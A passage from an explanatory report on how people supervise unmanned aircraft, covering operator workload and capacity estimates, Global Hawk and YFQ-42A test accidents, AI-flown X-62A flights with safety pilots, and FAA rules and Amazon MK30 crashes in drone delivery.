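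After each trial, participants rated their awareness of the situation and their workload. Higher numbers mean more of each.

| | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

The drone was harder to monitor, partly because of how the researchers set up the trials. Other drones could come from 14 positions at three heights, while the cars came from eight positions on one level. The vest raised awareness ratings for both vehicles without significantly increasing workload.

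These ratings measure how aware people felt, and Wang and colleagues cite a study that found this kind of rating to be closer to confidence than to accurate knowledge. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles, but Wang and colleagues do not analyse how accurate those reports were. People felt more aware with only the vest than with only the screens, which could simply mean that a buzz on the back is easier to interpret than four camera pictures.

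The vest also depended on the simulation, which already had every vehicle's position. On a real aircraft, sensors would have to detect the hazard first. The vest may still be a good way to alert someone who is busy looking at something else.

### How many aircraft can one person manage?

The usual estimate uses neglect time, which is how long an aircraft can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor then needs to restore acceptable performance.

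Suppose the neglect time is 10 minutes and the interaction time is one minute. After dealing with the first aircraft, the supervisor has 10 minutes before it needs attention again. That is enough for 10 other aircraft, for a total of 11:

number of aircraft = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11

A supervisor with 11 aircraft would be busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy percent of 11 is 7.7, so seven aircraft would be a more realistic limit.

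Cummings and Mitchell's own correction is to add waiting time. An aircraft with a problem may have to wait because the supervisor is helping another one or because the supervisor has not noticed. If this adds one minute to each interaction, the estimate falls to six:

number of aircraft = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 10 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 6

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft that attacked air defences. Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds when the supervisor had not noticed their problem and 35 seconds when they were in a queue. Supervisors then took an average of 82 seconds to work out and send a solution, which the formula counts as interaction time. Adding the waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

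The 36% reduction was for the most automated version. Its software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This removed most of the routine work, but supervisors still failed to notice when an aircraft needed a new plan. (A veto also assumes that somebody is looking. With glances every 86 seconds and no alarm, Hart's runner-up would have seen only about a third of these countdowns before they ended.)

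Another version of the software highlighted busy periods and suggested ways to reschedule them. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the evidence for ranking the displays is weak. There is stronger evidence that unnoticed problems matter, because they caused the most delay in both the easier and the harder sessions.

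The correction treats waiting time as time the supervisor loses, which is reasonable when the supervisor is idle and has not noticed the problem. But an aircraft in a queue is waiting because the supervisor is already working on another one, so the formula counts that time twice. Waiting time also grows with the number of aircraft, so a figure measured with four can't be applied directly to 11. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many aircraft a person could control, not a prediction.

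### When two aircraft need help at once

A supervisor's average workload can seem manageable even if they are overloaded at some moments. If 20 aircraft each needed help 2% of the time, the supervisor would be busy about 40% of the time. The simple formula would give a capacity of 50 aircraft.

If faults are independent, no aircraft needs help 67% of the time, exactly one does 27% of the time, and two or more do 6% of the time. Over an eight-hour shift, two or more aircraft would need help at once for a total of about 29 minutes.

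Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that every aircraft gets help immediately. While a single supervisor helps one aircraft, a second has to wait, and a third may develop a problem in the meantime. A standard queueing calculation, which assumes that faults occur at random and that some take much longer to handle than others, raises the 6% to about 15%.

Supervisors can reduce waiting by sharing aircraft. Suppose five people look after 100 aircraft with the same 2% rate. By the simpler calculation, if each person has a fixed set of 20, at least one aircraft is waiting 27% of the time. If any of the five can take any aircraft, that falls to 1.5%.

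The disadvantage of sharing is that each rescue begins with a small handover to someone who may never have looked at the aircraft before, and who therefore needs longer to understand the problem. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation and could not measure it separately. Sharing works best for faults that someone new to the aircraft can understand quickly from the display.

These figures all apply only if faults are independent. If a storm also affects all 20 aircraft for 1% of the time, two or more need help about 7% of the time instead of 6%. But during the storm all 20 need help at once, and at one minute each, the last aircraft waits 19 minutes. A faulty software update could have the same effect, as could the failure of a shared network like the one that carried all of Skyward's control messages.

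Sharing work among supervisors helps little when a fault affects every aircraft, because every supervisor is then busy. Either the aircraft need to be able to wait safely, for example by holding in clear air or landing, or the supervisor needs one command that works for all of them. If that command is a mistake, it can affect the whole fleet.

Software can coordinate far more aircraft than a person can examine one by one. In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company describes an AI system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A separate set of rules can block unsafe actions, and a human approves consequential actions. If each aircraft needed one approval an hour, a single person doing nothing else would have 18 seconds for each. They would probably approve nearly everything, leaving most of the real checking to the rules.

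### Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

A fighter pilot who directs unmanned wingmen has to supervise them while flying another aircraft. The US Air Force calls these wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). One type, the YFQ-42A, recently fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). A weapons test like this doesn't measure how much of the pilot's attention the aircraft would take.

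The capacity formula gives a rough estimate of how many wingmen a pilot can direct. With the same 10 minutes and one minute, each wingman takes about 9% of the pilot's time. The pilot can therefore direct four wingmen within the 70% limit if flying the fighter takes 30%, but only one if it takes 60%.

The demands of flying and of supervising the wingmen also tend to rise at the same time. An enemy aircraft makes the fighter harder to fly and gives the wingmen more decisions to refer to the pilot, so a pilot who can supervise a given number of wingmen on the way to a fight may be unable to supervise that many during it. The pilot could hand them to someone on the ground or in a larger aircraft, but the handover would come when the pilot is busiest and would need a link that the enemy may be jamming. Otherwise, the wingmen must have more authority in combat than in transit so that they need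 less help from the pilot.

### From the simulator to real flights

Most of the people in these experiments were students, and few had much practice. The pilots who controlled one or two aircraft trained on the simulator for 10 to 12 minutes, and Cummings and Mitchell's participants trained for up to two hours. Professional crews know their consoles far better and would probably perform better on the same tasks.

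Other differences make the simulations too easy. Wickens and colleagues' pilots had up to one gauge fault on each five-to-eight-minute leg, so they had good reason to keep checking. According to FAA figures for US public operators, lost links are roughly a thousand times rarer. People usually get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer, so a professional who expects nothing to go wrong could easily miss a fault that a student in a simulation would catch.

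Classic vigilance experiments study rare signals directly, but usually with one person watching one display. Wohleber (2019) points out in *Vigilance and Automation* that supervising several aircraft is different because the operator has to switch between tasks with support from automation. Switching might keep operators alert, or it might leave them looking at the wrong aircraft when something happens.

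The stakes differ too, since Hart's participants were competing for a $250 gift card and nobody could die if they stopped watching. But the Predator pilots who feared falling asleep were operating armed aircraft, so real danger to people on the ground may not keep a crew as alert as one would expect.

Air forces and delivery companies therefore shouldn't use the percentages from these experiments to set the number of aircraft per supervisor. The comparisons are more likely to hold in real operations. A distinct alarm, which the Nogales crew lacked, helps people notice the faults it covers. Supervising a second aircraft leaves them less attention for anything without an alarm.

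Operators could get better measurements of response time from their own flights, because a ground station can record when a warning appears and when the crew first respond to it. For very rare faults, an instructor could occasionally simulate one during a quiet shift, with a safeguard that stops the crew's response from reaching the aircraft. That would test tired professionals at their own consoles in the tenth hour of a shift, which none of these experiments did.

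## Testing new flight software with and without a person on board

A simulator exposes a software error only if it models the conditions that trigger the error, so some errors first appear in flight. Testers can put a pilot on board to take over when that happens, or they can fly the aircraft with no one on board and accept that they may lose it.

Three US programmes made different choices about whether to put a person on board. The Global Hawk and the YFQ-42A drone wingman have no cockpit, while the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly, carries safety pilots. In all three, the main concern is an error that someone built in before take-off.

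### A termination command from another range

On 29 March 1999, the second Global Hawk prototype took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Twenty minutes later, at 41,000 feet, it went into a rolling vertical dive and crashed in the desert, according to an Associated Press story in the Las Vegas Sun (1999). A crewed F-16 chase plane was following it. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reported that the Global Hawk had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral.

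The aircraft was responding to a flight-termination command. Test ranges use these commands to bring down an unmanned aircraft before it can reach a populated area, a form of oversight that an aircraft with a test pilot does not normally need. This command, which was not meant for the aircraft, came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where officials were testing equipment for the Global Hawk's first military exercise and did not know that one was in the air. Norris put the distance between the base and the aircraft at more than 250 kilometres.

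The Global Hawk received the signal because it flew so high. At 41,000 feet, an aircraft has a line of sight to a ground transmitter up to about 470 kilometres away, if no hills block it. At 10,000 feet, the limit is about 240 kilometres, so a lower-flying aircraft in the same place would probably have received nothing. The accident board found that the Global Hawk had lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest one.

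*Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the test programme (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), points out that no one on board or on the ground could make the aircraft disregard the command. The chase pilot could see the dive but could not stop it. Giving the crew a cancel button would have created another problem, since a safety officer may need to bring an aircraft down because its crew have lost control or misjudged the danger.

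People had better chances to prevent the accident before the flight. The accident happened on a Monday, when the contractor, Ryan, was repeating a flight it had aborted three days earlier. According to the accident report, Ryan had not followed the notification procedures for the revised mission. Some participants told Drezner and Leonard that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, but the person who normally coordinated radio frequencies was on leave.

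Even a correct notice might not have reached Nellis. According to FlightGlobal, the rules required frequency coordination only within a single training area, and the two bases were in different ones. The Air Force later changed its procedures. The loss also helped prompt work on a new termination system, according to a briefing on joint work by NASA and the Air Force Flight Test Center. One common type of termination system at the time responded to a simple sequence of three tones, which left little room to specify which aircraft the command was meant for.

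### How planners wrote a Global Hawk flight

The second accident that year, the 155-knot taxi run described earlier, began with the mission plan. An accident board, quoted by Williams, explained that a Global Hawk plan had to include everything the crew of a manned aircraft would do on the flight.

| Time before the flight | Work on the plan |
|---|---|
| Up to 270 days | Organisations begin negotiating the mission, targets and routes |
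| 90 days | Mission planners become actively involved |
| Once the targets are final | Planners take three to five weeks to write and validate the plan |
| 18 days | A ten-day validation begins, including any corrections |

The plan also needed instructions for failures along the way, such as where to land and how to leave the runway, so the checking could grow much faster than the route. For a hypothetical flight with 300 waypoints and four contingency routes at each, a planner who spent five minutes on each contingency route would need 100 hours to check all 1,200. A planner short of time would naturally concentrate on the route the aircraft was expected to fly, but the contingency routes matter most when something has gone wrong.

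Global Hawk planners were short of time. According to Drezner and Leonard, the Air Force's standard planning system was not designed for long missions with hundreds of waypoints. The contractors knew when they bid that a system fit for sustained operations would cost much more. The programme chose not to pay for one because its goal was to demonstrate that the aircraft was useful, and no one had defined that to include flying often.

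Delays then shortened the demonstration phase, and staff ended up working on five or more exercises at once. An Air Force test squadron that sometimes did half the planning said afterwards that it had expected the process to break down.

The same squadron showed that crews could do more during a flight than the designers had intended. One operator said that the Global Hawk was supposed to be used like a "wind-up toy", but squadron members found workarounds to make it photograph targets outside its plan. They could do this because they knew what the plan contained, but they could not correct an instruction they did not know about.

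### Taxiing at 155 knots

On 6 December 1999, the third prototype had trouble with the temperature in its avionics bay, and its crew ordered it home early. Because of traffic at Edwards, it had to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing, and nobody had validated the taxi commands in that plan.

The aircraft landed well. Liang (2000) reported in *Air Force* that it came to a full stop, then suddenly accelerated and veered off the main runway. It came to rest with its nose in the sand.

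Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces the taxi speed to a rule in the planning software. If two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount, the software inserted 155 knots, the speed for a descent. Two of the taxi waypoints differed by more than that amount, although both were on the ground. The software worked as its developers had programmed it, as Watchkeeper's landing software later did when it registered touchdowns in mid-air.

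The accounts differ on some details. Williams says the aircraft landed at an alternate airport, whereas Liang and RAND place the accident at Edwards. Drezner and Leonard say the plan made the aircraft accelerate and turn right as it would after take-off, and they do not mention the descent rule. But in both accounts, the error was already in the plan before take-off.

A pilot on board would almost certainly have prevented this accident. Pilots control their own speed when they taxi, and none would choose to taxi at 155 knots. A turn at that speed needs about 60 times as much sideways force as the same turn at 20 knots, because the force rises with the square of the speed. By the time the Global Hawk's crew could see it accelerating, the error had already taken effect. Neither Williams nor Drezner and Leonard say whether the crew had a command that could have stopped the aircraft in time.

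The planner was best placed to catch the error because the planner had the taxi speed and days in which to question it. Software could have helped by rejecting any taxi speed above, say, 30 knots. Aircraft don't taxi that fast, so the check would work without any information about the contingency that would eventually bring the aircraft to that waypoint.

The Air Force stopped Global Hawk test flights until March 2000 and changed how planners validated missions. The flight test centre at Edwards also took over responsibility for the tests from Ryan. Some participants thought the centre would have worked more slowly and might have avoided the accident. The command running the demonstrations, however, complained about more bureaucracy and rules.

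### Safety pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft, which also makes it convenient for testing AI software. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

DARPA announced the results in April 2024. It reported 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over that period. The safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

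That is a good result, but 21 flights are too few to show that the software was safe. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, no takeovers in 21 flights would be compatible with a true takeover rate of up to about 13% per flight. The software also changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights did not all test the same version. The record is better evidence for the method, in which having people on board who could take control let engineers keep changing software they could not yet fully trust.

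In May 2024, an AI-controlled fighter jet carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that it manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed jet. Kendall showed strong confidence in the AI by flying with it, but one more uneventful flight adds very little evidence about rare failures.

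The X-62A has since moved from dogfighting to finding targets with its own sensors. In April 2026, AI software used data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). In another series of flights that month, the test team flew an AI agent from an outside developer. They also tested rules meant to keep the AI within limits its users had set, according to a caption to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

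The Air Force had planned to choose three research projects for the X-62A's flights in fiscal 2027 and 2028, but received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). The aircraft is getting a better radar and more computing power.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16, fitted with a conversion kit, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, so a pilot who turns the AI off gets back the flight controls that the Air Force has used for many years.

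The safety pilot still has to notice the error in time. Two jets approaching head-on, each at 550 miles per hour, close at nearly 500 metres per second. If they are one kilometre apart, the pilot has about two seconds to recognise a bad manoeuvre, take over and turn away. Automatic limits are therefore useful even with a pilot on board, and the Air Force was right to test them before it needed them on an aircraft with no pilot on board.

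A safety pilot on board helps less as the tests move to longer ranges. In a dogfight, the pilot can look out and see whether the AI is turning the right way. DARPA's next programme concerns combat beyond visual range, where the pilot would have to judge the AI's choice of target mainly from sensor displays. A person on the ground could look at the same displays if the data link could carry them, but a pilot on board could still switch off the AI if the link failed.

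### The YFQ-42A's new autopilot

The YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's CCAs, first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from its manufacturer's airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured no one.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the mishap to an autopilot miscalculation for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and reviewed the mishap with the Air Force. Flights resumed on 20 May after a 44-day pause, a company spokesperson told Defense One (*General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*).

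The faulty autopilot was a new design, built for a fighter's sharp turns, and had flown about 43 sorties. General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 on aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," the company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week.

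Trimble describes it as a nonlinear inversion autopilot. This type of autopilot uses a mathematical model of how the aircraft responds to its controls, working backward to calculate the control movements that would produce a desired motion. The calculation can only be as accurate as the model, which has to include the aircraft's weight and balance.

Suppose the model's weight is 10% too low. To fly level, an aircraft needs lift equal to its weight:

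lift needed = mass × *g*

lift commanded = 0.9 × mass × *g*

downward acceleration = 0.1 × *g* ≈ 1 m/s²

After three seconds, the aircraft would be more than four metres too low and sinking at three metres per second. An error in the centre of gravity would instead make the nose pitch up or down, because the lift would act at the wrong distance from the balance point. An autopilot normally measures and corrects such deviations, but has little room to do so just after take-off. General Atomics has not published the size or direction of its error, so this example shows only why the mistake is dangerous.

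The autopilot is part of the software layer that handles the basics of flying. The "AI pilot" is separate mission autonomy software, which other companies write and which decides on manoeuvres from a human operator's basic directions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The crash is therefore evidence about new flight-control software, not about whether AI can be trusted to choose manoeuvres.

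A safety pilot in the X-62A, a converted F-16, can disable the AI and fall back on proven flight controls, but this doesn't remove a fault in the flight controls themselves. If the YFQ-42A had carried a pilot, that pilot might have needed a separate backup control system to have any chance of saving it. The crews of the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights could not overcome software that kept pushing the nose down.

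It is unclear from the published statements by General Atomics and the Air Force, or from Alexander's interview, whether a remote operator could have intervened. These sources do not include whether an operator noticed the fault, how many seconds passed before the impact, or whether the ground station had any command that would have helped. Without that information, the crash can't be counted as evidence that distance weakened oversight or that it made no difference.

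### The case for accepting test losses

The Air Force presented the crash as support for its approach. In *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the service's fighter programmes, told Breaking Defense that it was right to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He considered losing an aircraft in a test better than moving slowly or discovering the fault in combat.

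The size of the planned fleet is the best argument for testing new flight software with no one on board. The Air Force wants at least 500 first-generation CCAs by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Suppose a fault destroys one aircraft in every 50 flights. If nobody found it until 500 aircraft were in service, and each flew once before anyone reacted, the Air Force would lose about ten. A test crash destroys one aircraft but reveals the fault, and engineers can then correct the software on all the others. If a pilot saves the aircraft by reacting quickly, engineers will learn of the fault only if somebody investigates the near miss, which nobody did effectively after the Altair's engine restart in 2004.

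Leaving the aircraft empty also lets engineers start flying sooner. Suppose new software fails dangerously on one flight in 50, and a safety pilot recovers the aircraft four times out of five. Over 100 flights, an unmanned programme would lose two aircraft on average. A crewed programme would lose an average of 0.4, but each crash would endanger the people on board, of whom there would be two in a two-seat aircraft like the X-62A. Most test organisations would reject that risk, so they would have to make the software or its backup much safer before the first flight.

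But Helfrich's argument has limits. He said the programme had "pushed the envelope", but the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, and the published cause is a miscalculation of its weight and balance. That sounds more like a mistake than a discovery at the edge of performance, and engineers might have found it in a simulator by varying the aircraft's load. It isn't clear from the public statements whether they tried. Accepting losses is reasonable for faults that only a flight can reveal, but it can become an excuse for skipping cheaper checks.

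DarkStar, a stealthy unmanned aircraft developed alongside the Global Hawk, had significant anomalies on its first flight in March 1996. According to Drezner and Leonard, the team had not sufficiently resolved them when the aircraft flew again 24 days later and crashed on take-off. The next DarkStar flew 26 months later and logged only six hours before the Pentagon cancelled the programme. The team may have been more willing to make the second flight because no one was on board, though nothing in Drezner and Leonard's account proves this.

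The length of the interruption is a rough measure of what each loss cost:

| Accident | Earlier flights | Time until flying resumed |
|---|---|---|
| DarkStar, April 1996 | 1 | 26 months |
| Global Hawk, March 1999 | 17 | Under 11 weeks |
| Global Hawk, December 1999 | 40 | Three to four months |
| YFQ-42A, April 2026 | About 43 at most, with the new autopilot | 44 days |

Spare aircraft explain part of the difference. General Atomics had built several YFQ-42As, and a competing CCA from Anduril, the YFQ-44A, flew several sorties in the week of the crash. The Global Hawk programme had fewer aircraft and much scarcer equipment. The March crash destroyed its only complete sensor suite, which was worth more to the programme than the airframe, and the taxi accident damaged another. As a result, the demonstrations produced no representative images from the aircraft's optical and infrared cameras.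 The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so its safety pilots protect the test aircraft as well as themselves.

The Air Force did become more cautious when other people could be hurt. In November 2026, the YFQ-42A fired a missile at a digital target over the China Lake range (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Stassis, reporting the test on 1 December, wrote that the airspace was secluded. The first Global Hawk accident had happened over the same range.

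Before firing a live missile, the test team had flown with inert weapons to check the aircraft's handling and its data link to the missile. They also checked that the aircraft carried out the operator's commands precisely. By then the Air Force had ordered both types of CCA into production, so any fault found from now on may have to be corrected on aircraft that squadrons are waiting for.

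## Delivery drones: one supervisor for many aircraft, and the rules for it

A fighter pilot can probably direct only a few drone wingmen, but delivery companies want one person to supervise dozens of aircraft. The fee for delivering a bottle of shampoo can't cover the cost of a dedicated pilot for each flight. The best-known operators in the United States are Amazon's Prime Air; Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company; and Zipline, which first flew blood to hospitals in Rwanda.

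### What the software decides

Amazon's current delivery drone, the MK30, does nearly all of its own flying. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that it takes off vertically on six propellers, switches to winged flight and cruises at up to 73 miles per hour, serving customers within about 7.5 miles. It drops the package from about 13 feet. ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a noise study for a planned service near Kansas City, describes how the drone then climbs vertically and follows a predefined route home. A footnote in the study calls the drone "independently safe".

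If the MK30 meets bad weather, an obstacle or another aircraft, it can begin what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. It goes back to vertical flight, scans the ground with its own sensors and picks a clear spot, probably a better one than a supervisor miles away would choose from a map.

Wing similarly says that its software plans each route, checks the aircraft's health and responds to problems. According to the company, individual flights "do not require human interaction", and its pilots oversee whole service areas. Wing is describing its own product, but its account is consistent with the FAA's approvals, which require the drones to follow planned routes automatically and allow manual flying only "as necessary".

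The approvals also specify what information and controls the supervisor must have. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline's delivery operations requires a ground control station that displays each drone's altitude, position, direction, speed, battery level and link strength. The station must alert the pilot to degraded performance, a lost link, an intrusion or a drone leaving its permitted area. It must also be able to trigger automatic emergency actions, such as returning home, descending or holding position. The supervisor's own commands are often limited to much the same actions: hold, return or land.

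These commands are enough for many emergencies if someone sends them in time, but the pilot's legal duties can be much broader. One of the 95 conditions in Zipline's authorisation for paid deliveries requires the pilot in command to steer the drone well clear of crewed aircraft and other drones (FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*). At Amazon, remote pilots took over from human observers on the ground, while the drone's detect-and-avoid system "performs most of the work" (FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*). A pilot who depends on software to detect other aircraft can carry out a duty like Zipline's only if the software raises an alert.

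The supervisor can also be several states away. UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, asked the FAA to let it move its pilots from the delivery sites to a centre in Kentucky, from which they would conduct flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. Wing later received its own approval under the same exemption as UPS, with some changes to the conditions, according to Revolution.Aero's *Wing granted BVLOS authorisation by FAA*.

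### How many drones per person

The US rule for small drones, Part 107, allows a person to fly only one aircraft at a time, but the FAA can waive this limit. The waiver for Zipline's delivery operations sets the limit at six drones, while the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2024) for Zipline sets it at 35. An FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) set Wing's limit at 50 for one summer, and a later FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) now sets it at 100.

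| | Zipline, 35 drones | Zipline, 6 drones | Wing, 50 drones | Wing, 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | March 2024 to January 2028 | January 2025 to September 2028 | May to August 2025 | September 2025 to September 2029 |
| Beyond line of sight | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Observers | Watch at least two miles around each drone | Ordinary line-of-sight rule | Ordinary line-of-sight rule | Watch at least two miles around each drone |
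| Other limits | No carrying goods for hire | Parachute; at least 150 feet up when flying over people | Only where access is restricted to participants | No carrying goods for hire beyond line of sight |

A company that carries other people's goods beyond line of sight needs approval as an air carrier under a different set of rules, Part 135, and the number of drones per pilot depends on its exemption and approved procedures. The limit of 100 therefore doesn't by itself allow one Wing pilot to supervise 100 paid deliveries across a suburb. Wing says publicly that its pilots oversee "multiple simultaneous flights" but gives no number.

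The waivers for 35 and 100 drones also involve people who aren't counted in the ratio, because observers have to watch the sky around every drone in flight. A few could cover 100 drones flying close together, but a fleet spread over a city would need many. A light aircraft at 120 miles per hour and a drone at 70, flying straight at each other, would close a two-mile gap in 38 seconds. In that time the observer has to notice the aircraft and tell the pilot, who has to find the right drone on the screen and move it. The FAA sensibly requires a hands-free, two-way connection between pilot and observer, with a backup.

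The pilot can't examine each drone for long. An MK30 takes about six minutes to fly 7.5 miles at full cruising speed. In that time, a pilot checking 100 drones in turn would have less than four seconds for each. With 35 drones it would be about ten seconds, and with six about a minute. At the higher ratios, the pilot has to rely on alerts, which in the workload experiments helped people notice the faults they covered but not other problems.

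The FAA seems aware that one fault could affect many drones. Under both of the larger waivers, the failure of one system must not cause loss of control of other drones, and Zipline must plan its routes so that faults do not spread. Each Wing drone needs an independent system for ending the flight safely if the control system fails. These conditions address one drone's failure harming another, but they do much less about a hazard that every drone on a route will meet, such as a storm or a new building.

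Police drones have had lower limits. DroneXL (2026) describes approvals for one pilot to supervise up to four Skydio drones, and reports that workload was the FAA's main question. A police pilot presumably has to watch the camera feed and decide where to go next, whereas a parcel drone already has its destination.

### Motors that stopped in the air

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 delivery drone was 217 feet above Amazon's test range at Pendleton, Oregon, when its software cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, the same happened to a second MK30 at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account of the investigation documents, says faulty readings from the lidar, a laser sensor, had made the software register a landing.

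Without air resistance, a fall from 217 feet takes under four seconds and ends at about 80 miles per hour. The MK30 weighs 83 pounds and has no parachute. The NTSB's record, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, lists one uninjured person, presumably the remote pilot, since nobody was on board. If so, the pilot was in charge of the flight but had almost no time to diagnose the fault and restart the motors.

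The people at the range had four minutes between the crashes, which is not long to suspect the software from a single wreck. If anyone had suspected it straight away, they might have brought the second drone down under power, though it would have been landing with the same sensors.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The trigger is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse, but FLYING says the board's final report found no rain in the area that day. Both could be true if something other than rain triggered the fault that day.

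Squat switches, metal prongs that physically confirm a landing, might have prevented both crashes. Earlier Amazon drones had them, but Amazon left them off the MK30, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. Thales had similarly removed a wheel switch from Watchkeeper, whose software then registered landings in mid-air.

These crashes can also count in favour of Amazon's testing, because the software upgrade failed while the company was trying it out over a test range rather than over people's homes. Amazon paused its flights and changed the software, but said that the crashes weren't the "primary reason" for the pause. It had also found, but only after it began flying in the Arizona desert, that dust could interfere with the altitude sensors. Deliveries resumed in April 2025.

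Some of the crashes at Pendleton happened during planned tests. Two drones collided there in September 2024 during tests of engine failure. On 21 February 2025, Amazon was testing the MK30's contingency landing during the climb after a delivery. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 on purpose. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30. Staging hazards while people watch is a good way to look for faults, but a cart and a drone are both much easier to detect than a cable, and cables later caused trouble on the same part of the flight.

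### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on paid delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's narratives, which give the times:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0530 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| About 0658 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
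| 0730–0800 | Workers erect the crane |
| 0947:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 0949:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 0956:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 0958:04 | It begins to descend from about 200 feet |
| 0958:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane |

The second drone was flying east and its last position was beyond the crane, so it probably began to descend when it hit the boom. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire.

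The crane operator was the first person known to have noticed either collision. He felt something hit the boom, stopped work and was investigating when the second drone arrived. No remote pilot appears in the narratives. If one was watching the first flight, a map display would have shown a normal flight until the data stopped. At 73 miles per hour, the drone would have covered the last 150 feet in 1.4 seconds. The drones' sensors did not prevent the collisions, although Amazon designs the MK30 to land when it meets an unexpected obstacle.

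The second collision was much easier to prevent. The first drone's data had stopped seven minutes and 22 seconds before the second one took off. A rule that no drone may fly a route where another has disappeared until someone finds out why would have prevented that take-off, even if nobody knew about the crane. Software could apply this rule without human attention, or a supervisor could have applied it with a simple command to keep the second drone on the ground.

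This drone did not reappear, and checking is worth a few late parcels. The rule would be annoying if drones often lost their links briefly and then reappeared.

The morning scan was an earlier chance to spot the danger. Amazon's crews looked for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up between 32 and 62 minutes after the morning scan. If cranes go up at random times between two scans five hours apart, each will stand for an average of two and a half hours before the next scan. Hourly scans would reduce this to half an hour, which is still enough time for three flights spaced as closely as those two. The crane was already on the site at 0658, folded up, so someone checking for machines that might be raised later could have marked the route as doubtful. A call from the building site would have been better still.

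The first drone recorded a height of about 200 feet above the ground, and the top of the crane was at about 197 feet, but the crane's operator estimated the impacts at 150 to 165 feet. His estimate could easily be wrong by that much. An error in the drone's recorded altitude could also explain the gap, but the narratives don't establish that there was one.

Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona the day after the collisions and, citing its own internal review, said they would resume the following day (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The FAA and NTSB had only just announced their investigations. NTSB Reports (2025) lists the file on the first collision as a factual report, which normally comes before the board's finding of probable cause.

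### Cables above the garden

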